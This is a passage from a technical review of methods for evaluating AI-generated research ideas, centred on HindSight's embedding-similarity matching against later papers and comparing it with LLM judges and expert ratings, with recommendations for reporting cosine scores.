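where ĉ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the pool gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1. The term v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. The idea's score is the highest h among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

Suppose the citation counts in the pool run from 0 to 10,000, and an idea matches two papers. One appeared at one of the seven leading conferences and has 50 citations, so its score is 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 = 0.403. The other appeared elsewhere and has 3,000 citations, so its score is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The idea gets the higher score, 0.403. A paper from outside the seven conferences would need at least 6,667 citations to outscore an uncited paper from one of them.

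### Two ways of generating ideas

Jiang had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas. Half came from a simplified version of ResearchAgent, a system that builds ideas from the literature. It had the model find an open problem in a seed paper and then propose a method, retrieving other papers from before the cutoff for both steps. For the other half, the model received only a topic name and an instruction to propose an idea. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then rated all the ideas from 1 to 10.

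| | ResearchAgent | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with a match | 81% | 42% |
| Average number of matches | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| LLM judge: overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| LLM judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| LLM judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| LLM judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

ResearchAgent's mean HindSight score is 2.5 times the plain prompt's, but the LLM judge's overall ratings of the two hardly differ. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

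Most of the 2.5-fold gap comes from the match rate. Among ideas with a match, the mean score is 0.37 (0.297/0.81) for ResearchAgent and 0.28 (0.119/0.42) for the plain prompt, a ratio of only 1.3. The number of matches may explain part of the remaining gap, because the score keeps only the best match. If one paper in ten came from a leading conference, 11 random matches would include at least one such paper 69% of the time, and 8 would do so 57% of the time.

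The median of 0.403 is barely above the 0.4 that a leading conference adds on its own. The score for a typical ResearchAgent idea therefore reflects little more than the fact that SPECTER2 found a conference paper within the cutoff.

### How much depends on the cutoff

At a cutoff of 0.93 or below, almost every idea has a match, and ResearchAgent's mean score is only 1.1 times the plain prompt's. The ratio rises with the cutoff and reaches 3.8 at 0.965. Raising the cutoff from 0.93 to 0.965 reduces the largest angle between embeddings that counts as a match by only about six degrees, from 21.6 to 15.2.

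ResearchAgent stayed ahead at every cutoff that Jiang tried, so the finding that its ideas lie closer to later papers is fairly reliable, but the size of the advantage is not. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two systems well, so that separation is not independent evidence. An evaluator could avoid this problem by setting the cutoff on other data, such as pairs of papers that experts consider to contain the same idea.

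At 0.93, nearly every idea has matches, so differences in the score come mainly from the impact of the papers near each idea, and that impact was almost the same for both systems. HindSight therefore gives little evidence that retrieval steers ideas towards more influential work.

A search through a large pool can also produce matches by chance. Suppose one unrelated paper in 50,000 passed the cutoff, independently of the others. An idea would then have at least one false match with probability

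$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{27{,}589} \approx 0.42$$

which is the plain prompt's match rate. A rate of one in 16,600 would give 81%. The real rate is unknown, because Jiang gives no baseline distribution for ideas and unrelated papers. With a pool this large, even a tiny error rate could account for many of the matches.

### Papers the generator may have seen

A test of foresight works only if the generator has not seen the later papers. HindSight keeps them out of the retrieval step, but the training data of Llama-3.3-70B runs to December 2023, six months past the literature cutoff. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin against leaks, but they make leaks possible, because the model may have trained on papers from June to December 2023, which HindSight counts as future work. A safe design would put the literature cutoff after the end of the training data.

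The study's clearest success falls in this window. An idea for a multimodal adapter framework for controllable image generation matched *IP-Adapter* by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a paper with 1,397 citations, at a cosine of 0.977. *IP-Adapter* came out in August 2023, two months after the literature cutoff and four months before the training data ended. Papers from early in the window have also had the most time to collect citations, so the ones the model may have seen tend to have the highest impact scores.

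Exposure alone can't explain the gap between the two systems, because both use the same model. But a prompt full of related abstracts may make the model more likely to reproduce something from its training data than a bare topic name does. Counting only matches with papers from January 2024 onwards would remove most of this doubt without generating any new ideas.

Other benchmarks have looked for an effect of exposure and found none. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had LLM agents write proposals from literature up to the end of 2025 and compared them with papers researchers in the same areas published in 2026. Four of the six models may have seen papers from 2026 in training. These four averaged 14% of the rate at which the human papers matched one another, compared with 26% for the two older models, which could not have seen any of those papers.

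*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, which gives a model a topic's recent literature and checks its five best ideas against papers from roughly the next four months. For GPT-4.1, at least one idea matched in 74.4% of the earlier periods, whose papers the model may have seen, and in 72.8% of the later ones. The interval for the difference runs from −5 to +9 percentage points. This comparison is not conclusive, because the periods also differ in other ways, but it does not suggest that the matches come mainly from the model having seen the papers.

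*Reconstruction* (2026) asks models to recover a paper's idea from the literature that preceded it. It hides the paper's title and abstract and gives the references anonymous labels, but these steps can't remove what a model learned in training.

### Ahead of the literature or just close to it?

Even if a system has never been exposed to later papers, the ideas it generates from earlier ones can score close to them without predicting anything. SPECTER2 was trained on citations, so a paper's embedding tends to lie near those of the later papers that cite it. An idea that barely differs from its seed paper would therefore also lie near them.

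Two controls could test this. The first would embed the abstracts of the 100 seed papers and search the same pool. If about 80 of them had a match at 0.96, ResearchAgent's 81% would be no evidence of foresight. The second would also search papers from before June 2023. An idea that is as close to those papers as to later ones may describe existing work.

The IP-Adapter match shows why the second control matters. Ye and colleagues discuss earlier adapters for controlling image generation, including ControlNet and T2I-Adapter, both released in February 2023. Their contribution is a set of separate attention layers for image features, which let a user give an image as a prompt alongside text. The matched idea, as Jiang summarises it, includes no such mechanism, so the cosine of 0.977 could come from a line of work that existed before the cutoff.

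The gap between the systems may also come from how specific their prompts were. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to retrieve the ten nearest later papers for each proposal, then had an LLM judge score how well the best one agreed with it. Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 when its prompt contained only a research question derived from a published paper. It scored 63.0 when the prompt also included earlier papers that had inspired that paper, and 51.3 when the prompt included those earlier papers without the question.

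Wang and colleagues also adapted two systems that build ideas from retrieved literature. The systems scored 55.3 and 60.8, below the plain prompt, although they were designed for open-ended idea generation, not forecasting. In HindSight, the plain prompt named one of ten broad topics, while ResearchAgent started from a particular paper. To isolate the effect of retrieval, the plain prompt and ResearchAgent would need the same starting point.

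### Would an expert call it a match?

No expert checked whether HindSight's matches contain the same idea, and evidence from human papers suggests that many do not. Zhong and colleagues had an LLM judge compare each human paper from 2026 with its five nearest neighbours from the same area. Depending on the area, 19% to 28% of the papers shared their problem with at least one neighbour, but only 4% to 7% shared their approach.

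If real papers from one research community share an approach this rarely, it is unlikely that 81% of machine-written ideas share one with a later paper. HindSight's pool is at least five times as large as any of those areas, so an idea has more chances to share an approach with a paper in it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

HindSight's cosine cutoff seems to be much more lenient than an LLM judge. In IdeaForecastBench, an LLM judge reads the ten papers nearest to each idea. With the prompting method that worked best, it accepted an average of 0.6 papers (6%) for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 to 1.6 (15% to 16%) for two Qwen2.5 models. HindSight's cutoff accepted an average of 9.0 of the 20 nearest papers (45%) for ResearchAgent. This comparison is rough because the encoders and pools differ.

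Experts would also need a clear definition of a match. In a study of an earlier version of IdeaForecastBench, Li and colleagues had eight people label 340 pairs of an idea and a paper without seeing the judge's verdict. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels implied that 46% of the judge's matches were correct. In an earlier round, one expert reconsidered disagreements after reading the judge's reasons and finally confirmed 36 of 40 matches. Readers who check HindSight's matches should therefore not see the cosine first.

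### Closeness to a published paper and expert preference

*Ideation Arena* includes a more direct test of how SPECTER2 behaves on generated proposals. Each task starts from a published paper, but the competing systems see only the titles and abstracts of the works it cites. A language model rewrote the published paper as a proposal in the same template as the generated ones, which removes most differences in format. The researchers then measured how close each generated proposal came to the rewritten paper.

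The average cosine similarity was 0.9346 between a generated proposal and the published paper's version, and 0.9326 between two generated proposals for the same task. The proposals resembled the published paper about as much as they resembled each other, which suggests that nearly all of the similarity comes from the shared topic and references.

If proposal-to-paper and proposal-to-proposal cosines both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.026, the figure for the papers on artificial consciousness, a cutoff of 0.96 would match 16% of the proposals to the published paper and 15% of the pairs of proposals to each other. The cutoff would reject most texts that share a topic and references, but a proposal would be hardly more likely to match the published paper than to match another machine's proposal.

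The researchers also tested whether the systems that experts preferred produced proposals closer to the published paper. They calculated a margin for each proposal by subtracting its average cosine with the other proposals for the task from its cosine with the published paper. A system that often recovered the paper's idea would have a positive margin.

| Rank by expert preference | Average margin |
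|---|---|
| 1–6 | −0.0041 |
| 7–12 | 0.0017 |
| 13–18 | −0.0186 |
| 19–24 | −0.0009 |

The margin did not rise with rank. Across the 24 systems, its Spearman correlation with expert preference was −0.04, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.08, so a strong positive relation is unlikely. The margins themselves are less certain, because their average over the four groups is −0.0055 while the two overall cosines differ by +0.0020. The researchers may have computed the group margins and the overall cosines on different sets of proposals.

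This result gives no support for using closeness to published work as a substitute for expert judgment of an idea, but it doesn't refute HindSight. The experts chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in, which may not be the idea that other researchers go on to publish. The test also compares each proposal with one particular paper, while HindSight accepts a match with any of 27,589.

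### Do vague ideas match more papers or fewer?

Jiang calls an idea "overhyped" if its LLM judge rating was above the median but its HindSight score was below the median. Jiang describes these ideas as grand but vague, and too abstract to match any specific paper. For example, the judge gave 8.0 to a game-theoretic framework for alignment in multi-agent systems, but the idea matched no paper.

The numbers don't fully support this description. ResearchAgent produced 26 overhyped ideas, but only 19 of its 100 ideas had no match, so at least 7 of the 26 matched a paper. Jiang also called the ideas vague after sorting them by score, which makes it easy to see vagueness in the ones that failed.

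Before looking at the outcomes, Li and colleagues sampled 832 ideas and had GPT-4.1-mini score how specific each was in its problem, method, scope and means of testing, without access to any later papers. Subtracting the total from 12 gives a generality score, where 12 is the broadest.

| Generality | Ideas | Share that matched a later paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 190 | 21% |
| 3–4 | 170 | 23% |
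| 5–6 | 329 | 35% |
| 7–12 | 143 | 41% |

The broadest ideas matched about twice as often as the most precise ones. This may help explain why Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, beat GPT-4.1. With the best prompting method, at least one of Qwen2.5-7B's five ideas matched in 95% of the periods, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1, but Qwen2.5-7B's ideas were also broader, with an average generality of 6.6 compared with 3.6.

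Breadth probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models. When Li and colleagues required the paper to contain the idea's specific novelty, the gap shrank only from 19 to 16 points. A broad idea can also pass this stricter test, so these figures don't measure how much of the gap comes from breadth. Their own trained forecaster wrote the broadest ideas, with an average generality score of 8.0, but had a match in only 55% of the periods. Across all the sampled ideas, the correlation between generality and matching was a modest 0.17.

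The two findings may differ because the matching methods differ. An LLM judge checks whether a paper fits the idea, and many papers fit a broad idea. Cosine similarity compares everything in the two texts, so an idea without details may not be close to any detailed abstract.

But a vague idea can also get a high cosine if it lies at the centre of a group of papers. A central text's average cosine with the papers is about the square root of their average cosine with each other. If the papers average more than about 0.922 with each other, the central text averages more than 0.96 and could match most of them. Proposals for the same task in *Ideation Arena* averaged 0.9326. One untested explanation for the game-theoretic idea's failure is that it combined several subjects and so lay far from the centre of any one topic. A direct test of the effect of vagueness would score a precise and a vague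 version of the same idea against the same papers, as Li and colleagues propose for their own benchmark.

### Ideas that nobody published

Jiang warns that a score of zero doesn't mean an idea is bad. Researchers may not have pursued it within 30 months, or the matching paper may be outside the ten topics. SPECTER2 may also miss a similar method when the two texts use different terms, as Kulikowski's comparison across fields confirms. Jiang suggests using adapters, several encoders, or a model that reads both texts together.

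*Sci-Reasoning* (2026) points out that the same earlier papers can inspire several valid directions, so an idea that differs from the published one may still be sound.

Jiang's most serious caveat is that HindSight favours conventional ideas and may undervalue those that open a new direction. Jiang accepts this because the framework measures whether an idea anticipates real trends, but it also weakens the conclusion about LLM judges. Among ResearchAgent's ideas, the HindSight score had a Spearman correlation of −0.29 with the judge's novelty rating, which Jiang attributes to a fault in the judge. But if most published papers are modest extensions of earlier work, even a perfect judge of novelty would give lower ratings to the ideas that match them, so the correlation doesn't show which measure is at fault. Among the plain prompt's ideas, the correlation was weaker, at −0.14, and not statistically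 significant.

Expert ratings can help settle whether unmatched ideas are worse. Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 machine-written proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. They identified matches with an LLM judge rather than a SPECTER2 cutoff. On a 0–100 scale, matched proposals scored 54 for expected success and unmatched ones 47, but their overall ratings were almost the same, at 39 and 38. Among the human papers, unmatched ones scored slightly higher than matched ones for expected success, at 72 against 69.

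A match is therefore weak evidence about a single proposal, and it can mislead evaluators who compare models. Of the six models in that study, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average overall rating, 22.5. The other five models got between 35.6 and 46.9.

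## What agrees better with experts, and when is cosine good enough?

HindSight uses a cosine cutoff to decide whether an idea matches a paper, but several other evaluations use an LLM judge. In the studies that compare both with experts, LLM judges usually agree with the experts better, though they cost more and have their own biases. Cosine is still useful for finding candidates in a large collection and for spotting near-copies.

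### LACER: a judge with examples for its scale

Ajith and colleagues built PRESCIENCE, a benchmark for predicting later papers. They found that existing similarity measures gave similar scores to very different predictions, and that it was unclear what the lowest scores meant. They therefore gave the benchmark's LLM judge, LACER, examples for its 1 to 10 scale, and made these examples in four steps.

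1. They took a target paper and one of the influential papers it cites, choosing one with a median amount of shared wording. This is the example for a score of 1, related work that is clearly different.
2. They paraphrased the target's abstract as the example for a score of 10.
3. GPT-5 wrote eight abstracts in between, for scores 2 to 9, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the model architecture.
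4. They put five such sequences into the judge's prompt.

One target paper finds a direction in a language model's internal activations that shows when a question can't be answered from the given text. GPT-4o predicted a framework for classifying questions as answerable, unanswerable or based on a false premise, and LACER scored this prediction 4. An agent built on GPT-5 predicted that models represent answerability along a roughly linear direction, and its prediction scored 9. Both predictions are on the right topic, but only the agent's contains the paper's main idea.

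The scale uses an influential cited paper as its example of a score of 1, but the judge gives such papers 4.3 on average. A score of 4 therefore means roughly "as close as an important source".

To test the measure, five people ranked candidate abstracts for ten target papers by how similar their ideas were to the target's. The table compares each measure with the resulting 250 expert rankings. The last column converts Kendall's tau into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

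| Compared with an expert's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LACER | 0.57 | 79% |
| Another expert | 0.53 | 77% |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 70% |
| ASPIRE | 0.35 | 68% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 64% |

Ajith and colleagues report no figure for SPECTER cosine. The closest metric here is ASPIRE, which compares embeddings of scientific papers. The annotators were benchmark authors and the sample was only ten target papers, so LACER's 0.04 lead over the experts means little, but its lead over BERTScore is four times as large.

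The measures also disagree about which models write the best predictions.

| Text compared with the real abstract | LACER | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paper, same category | 1.27 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random influential cited paper | 4.31 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o's prediction | 4.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.64 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

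By BERTScore, GPT-5 does about as well as a randomly chosen influential cited paper, with lower precision and higher recall. Its precision is no better than that of a random paper from the same category, possibly because GPT-5 adds specific details that the real abstract lacks, which lowers precision even if the main idea is right.

The random paper and the paraphrase give each measure a floor and a ceiling, so scores on different scales can be compared by their position between the two:

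$$\text{position} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For GPT-5, this is (5.64 − 1.27) / (10 − 1.27) = 0.50 under LACER, 0.14 under BERTScore recall, and 0 under BERTScore precision.

### Asking experts for the odd one out

People find it hard to rate the similarity of two ideas on a fixed scale. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) gave experts three comments on the same text and asked which was the most different. Teachers wrote some of the comments and language models wrote the rest. In one task, the comments assessed pupils' reasoning in a maths lesson, and in the other they suggested changes to a student's essay. Maths educators made 640 choices and English teachers made 458.

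The researchers then measured how far 36 automated methods were from the experts' choices. They used the Hellinger distance between the method's probabilities p for the three comments and the experts' probabilities q:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

The distance is 0 when the two agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common.

| Method | Maths reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
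| Equal probability for each comment | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Cosine, OpenAI's ada encoder | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring each pair | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

GPT-4.1 did best when it made the same kind of choice as the experts. It agreed with their majority choice about 70% of the time on comments they found easy to separate, but less than half the time on hard ones.

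The table probably makes cosine look worse than it is. A cosine compares two texts, so the researchers had to convert three cosines into three probabilities. Their formula gives comment C the probability

$$P(C) = \frac{s_{AB}}{s_{AB} + s_{AC} + s_{BC}}$$

where s is the similarity of two comments. Suppose the cosines are 0.90 for A and B, 0.85 for A and C, and 0.84 for B and C. C is clearly the odd one out, but its probability is only 0.90/2.59, or 0.35. If the experts also choose C, the distance is 0.641. If they choose A, it is 0.656. With cosines in such a narrow range, right and wrong choices both end up close to the 0.650 of an equal guess.

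Nam and colleagues also tried corrections that change how the embeddings are spread. On the essay feedback, one correction brought all 16 encoders to between 0.415 and 0.480, so the best was only 0.04 behind GPT-4.1. On the maths comments, another correction left every encoder worse than an equal guess, at 0.665 to 0.699. Encoders that often make confident but wrong choices would score this way, so the poor maths result probably isn't only due to the conversion. Counting how often the least similar comment was the experts' choice would have avoided the problem.

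A small test suggests that tone contributed to the low similarity scores. The researchers rewrote two low-scoring maths comments in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82% across five encoders, but the scores from two LLM judges changed by only 2% to 5%.

### Using embeddings to search and a judge to decide

An LLM judge can't read every pair of texts in a large search. HindSight has 200 ideas and 27,589 later papers, which make about 5.5 million pairs. If embeddings first pick the ten nearest papers for each idea, the judge reads only 2,000 pairs.

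The Future Alignment Score, which Wang and colleagues use for research proposals, works this way, with an OpenAI encoder for the search and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The final score is the highest of the judge's ten:

$$\text{FAS}(P) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{ten nearest papers}} \text{judge}(P, p)$$

The judge also scores the hypothesis, method, experiments and novelty claims separately, so an evaluator can see whether a proposal has the right question but the wrong method. A single cosine score can't show this.

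Taking the highest score rewards a proposal that matches any one paper, which makes sense when several directions are possible. But it also inflates scores by favoring matches the judge happened to overrate. If the judge's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of ten equally good matches would score about 1.5 points too high on average. This affects comparisons between systems less than absolute scores, because every system gets the same ten chances.

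If embeddings choose the candidates, the judge can't recover a match they miss. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. When they ranked the available papers by embedding distance, the named work had a median rank of 8. A list of ten would include it only a little more than half the time, so a longer list may justify the extra judge calls.

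Wang and colleagues compared their Future Alignment Score with human judgments on 120 pairs of proposals, each judged by three graduate students with reviewing experience. The students preferred proposals from the model trained to predict later papers over those from a model that was only prompted, and the score ranks the two models the same way. Against proposals derived from published papers, the trained model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. These results support using the score to rank systems, but they don't show whether experts would prefer an individual proposal that scores higher.

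### The limits of LLM judges

The choice of judge can change the result. PRESCIENCE usually uses GPT-5 as the judge. When Ajith and colleagues rescored the predictions with Claude Opus 4.5, the scores were lower throughout. The average for GPT-5's predictions fell from 5.66 to 4.65, while GPT-4o's fell only from 4.74 to 4.53, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 0.92 to 0.12. This would be expected if GPT-5 gives higher scores to text like its own, but it could have other causes.

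Ajith and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.97 between the two judges, but that figure includes the paraphrase, which scores far above everything else under both. Among the eight models alone, the correlation is 0.76.

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found a large difference between judges. The researchers built a database of findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers that language-model agents use to write research ideas. To test the agents, the researchers gave them only literature from before a real paper and checked whether any of up to ten ideas shared that paper's key mechanism. For the multi-agent version, GPT-6 Astra as judge found a shared mechanism for 21% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 as judge found one for 11%. For the single-agent version, the figures were 19% and 7%. Both judges still ranked these two versions above the nine competing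 systems on the overall grade, so the ranking of the best systems depended less on the judge than the match rate did.

InsightPro also had three experts score 72 ideas on six aspects, such as importance, novelty and soundness (whether the argument holds up). The average correlation between two experts was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, at 0.43. Soundness was the only aspect on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, and it was also the aspect on which the experts agreed least.

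Judges can also reward detail. Liu and colleagues scored the same core ideas as short cards and as longer research plans. For the multi-agent ideas, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 with the longer plans, while the importance score fell slightly. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a longer plan can defend its assumptions. Still, differences in detail can distort a judge's comparison of two ideas, much as they can distort cosine similarity.

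Small changes to the prompt also affect agreement with experts. When Nam and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the essay's topic and context, its distance from the experts on essay feedback rose from 0.374 to 0.455, making it slightly worse than BLEU.

A judge can agree with people without making the comparison it is supposed to make. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper's novelty after receiving information about similar papers. On conference papers that reviewers had clearly rated high or low for technical novelty, its Spearman correlation with the reviewers was 0.69. When Liu and Zhai instead gave the model information retrieved for a random other paper, the correlation was 0.68. Among accepted papers only, the correlation was at most 0.15. The model was apparently judging the general quality of the title and abstract. Giving a judge the wrong reference text is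 therefore a useful check, because its scores should fall sharply if it is using the reference.

LLM judges need more computation than cosine similarity. The maths part of IDEAlign had 15 comments on each of four lessons, which makes 455 possible groups of three per lesson and 1,820 in all. At the study's five GPT-4.1 runs per group, judging them all would take 9,100 calls. The cosine method needs 60 embeddings, one per comment.

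### What cosine does well

Embeddings do well on Liu and Zhai's main test. A novelty metric compares a paper with a pool of earlier papers, so its score should fall if someone adds a copy of the paper to the pool and rise if the pool is about another field. The researchers made such changes for 100 papers in each of ten AI research areas and counted how often each metric's score moved in the right direction, treating no change as a failure.

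| Change to the pool | Distance to nearest paper | Density of nearby papers | Word-matching check | AI Scientist's LLM judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Add a paraphrase | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Use papers from a distant field | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Add a quarter of the paper's claims, spread over other papers | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
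| Remove the papers it cites | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first two metrics use embeddings. They detected copies, paraphrases and a change of field almost perfectly, and did so better than either LLM system. The word-matching check was just as good with exact copies, worse with paraphrases, and useless for relevance. (The researchers ran the AI Scientist judge on only three areas because of its cost.)

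Using embeddings doesn't guarantee a good metric. Two other embedding-based metrics detected exact copies only 43% and 52% of the time. One embeds only titles, and the other reduces the embeddings to a new map for each pool.

These results are consistent with the tests in which encoders rated a negated sentence closer to the original than a paraphrase. Those tests compared the paraphrase with a sentence that differed from the original by one word, whereas Liu and Zhai's benchmark compares a paraphrased abstract with abstracts of other papers, which differ from the original in nearly everything. The benchmark has no papers with reversed findings, so it can't show whether the embedding metrics would score one as highly as a copy.

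The embedding metrics were much weaker when only part of a paper's content was already known. In the 197 cases from real reviews, adding the work the reviewer named lowered the nearest-paper novelty score only 25% of the time. In the other cases the score didn't change, because another paper was already closer.

OpenNovelty, an LLM system that cites evidence for its verdicts, did better at this. In a test on two of the areas, it identified the added text as prior work for all exact copies, 96–100% of paraphrases, and 76–78% of papers whose claims the researchers had spread over other papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 unchanged cases. So an LLM does help when it has to compare individual claims and show its evidence.

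#### One embedding for a whole answer

Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly for cosine in *CHECKEMBED*. They say that BERTScore and similar methods compare tokens or sentences because older encoders were too weak to represent a whole text, and that newer encoders, some with around 7 billion parameters, do not have this limit.

Their method has a language model answer the same question several times, embeds each complete answer, and compares the embeddings. Answers that agree are probably correct, while answers that differ widely may be made up. Evaluators can include a reference answer in the comparison, but the method doesn't need one.

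People marked each sentence in 238 machine-written biographies as accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong. With the best encoders, the embedding method had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with these marks, compared with 0.68 for BERTScore and 0.74 for a method that uses an inference model to check sentences against other answers. The embedding method was also at least 30 times faster than the inference-based one.

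GPT-4o as a judge reached only 0.39. This is weak evidence against judges in general, because GPT-4o is now an old model and InsightPro shows that stronger judges agree better with experts.

Cosine also suits this test unusually well because all the answers come from the same model and the same prompt, so they are similar in length, style and subject and differ mostly in content. However, agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that repeats the same mistake every time would get a high score.

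Small errors are harder to detect. Besta and colleagues had a model put 1 to 10 deliberate mistakes into its summaries of legal documents, and the scores fell clearly only after five mistakes. A single mistake was enough to lower the scores clearly for scientific descriptions.

As a rule of thumb, they also suggest trusting an answer if the average cosine is above 0.9 and the standard deviation is below 0.05. This doesn't work for every encoder. With SPECTER2, the papers on artificial consciousness would pass, although many of them have little in common.

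### How to report an embedding score

A few additions can make a reported cosine similarity much easier to interpret. Most need no data beyond the texts and references already in use.

1. **Name the encoder and the settings.** Readers need the exact model version, any adapter, the pooling method, the maximum number of tokens and any centering or rescaling. For SPECTER2, state whether the base model or the proximity adapter produced the embeddings.

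2. **Give a floor and a ceiling.** For the floor, score each generated text against the wrong references, preferably ones on the same question, as in the strictest BioEVAL baseline. For the ceiling, score paraphrases of the references in the same format as the generated texts. Suppose a system scores 0.93 with one encoder, where the floor is 0.88 and the ceiling 0.98, and 0.55 with another, where they are 0.20 and 0.90. Its position is 0.50 in both cases, although the raw scores differ by 0.38.

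3. **Match the lengths.** Keep the generated texts about as long as the references, and add the result of the length placebo where they differ.

4. **Include reversed statements.** Write versions of some references with a negation, a changed number or a weaker verb, and check whether they score below faithful paraphrases. The paraphrases and reversals should share about the same amount of wording with the original, as in Frias's 2×2 design. If the reversals score just as high, the cosine can show that a text is on the right subject but not that it is correct.

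5. **Check a sample against experts.** Experts can rank several texts or pick the odd one out, which is easier than giving a score. At least two should judge the same items, since their agreement shows how well any metric could be expected to do. If cosine makes the experts' choice in 70 of 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so a sample of this size can reveal a large problem but not a small difference between two metrics.

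A metric's correlation with the average of several experts' scores isn't directly comparable to the experts' correlation with each other, because averaging removes some of the noise. If three experts correlate with each other at 0.57, a fourth who agrees with them equally well would correlate at about 0.67 with their average. A metric that reaches 0.60 against the average therefore agrees with the experts less well than a fourth expert would, even though 0.60 is higher than 0.57.
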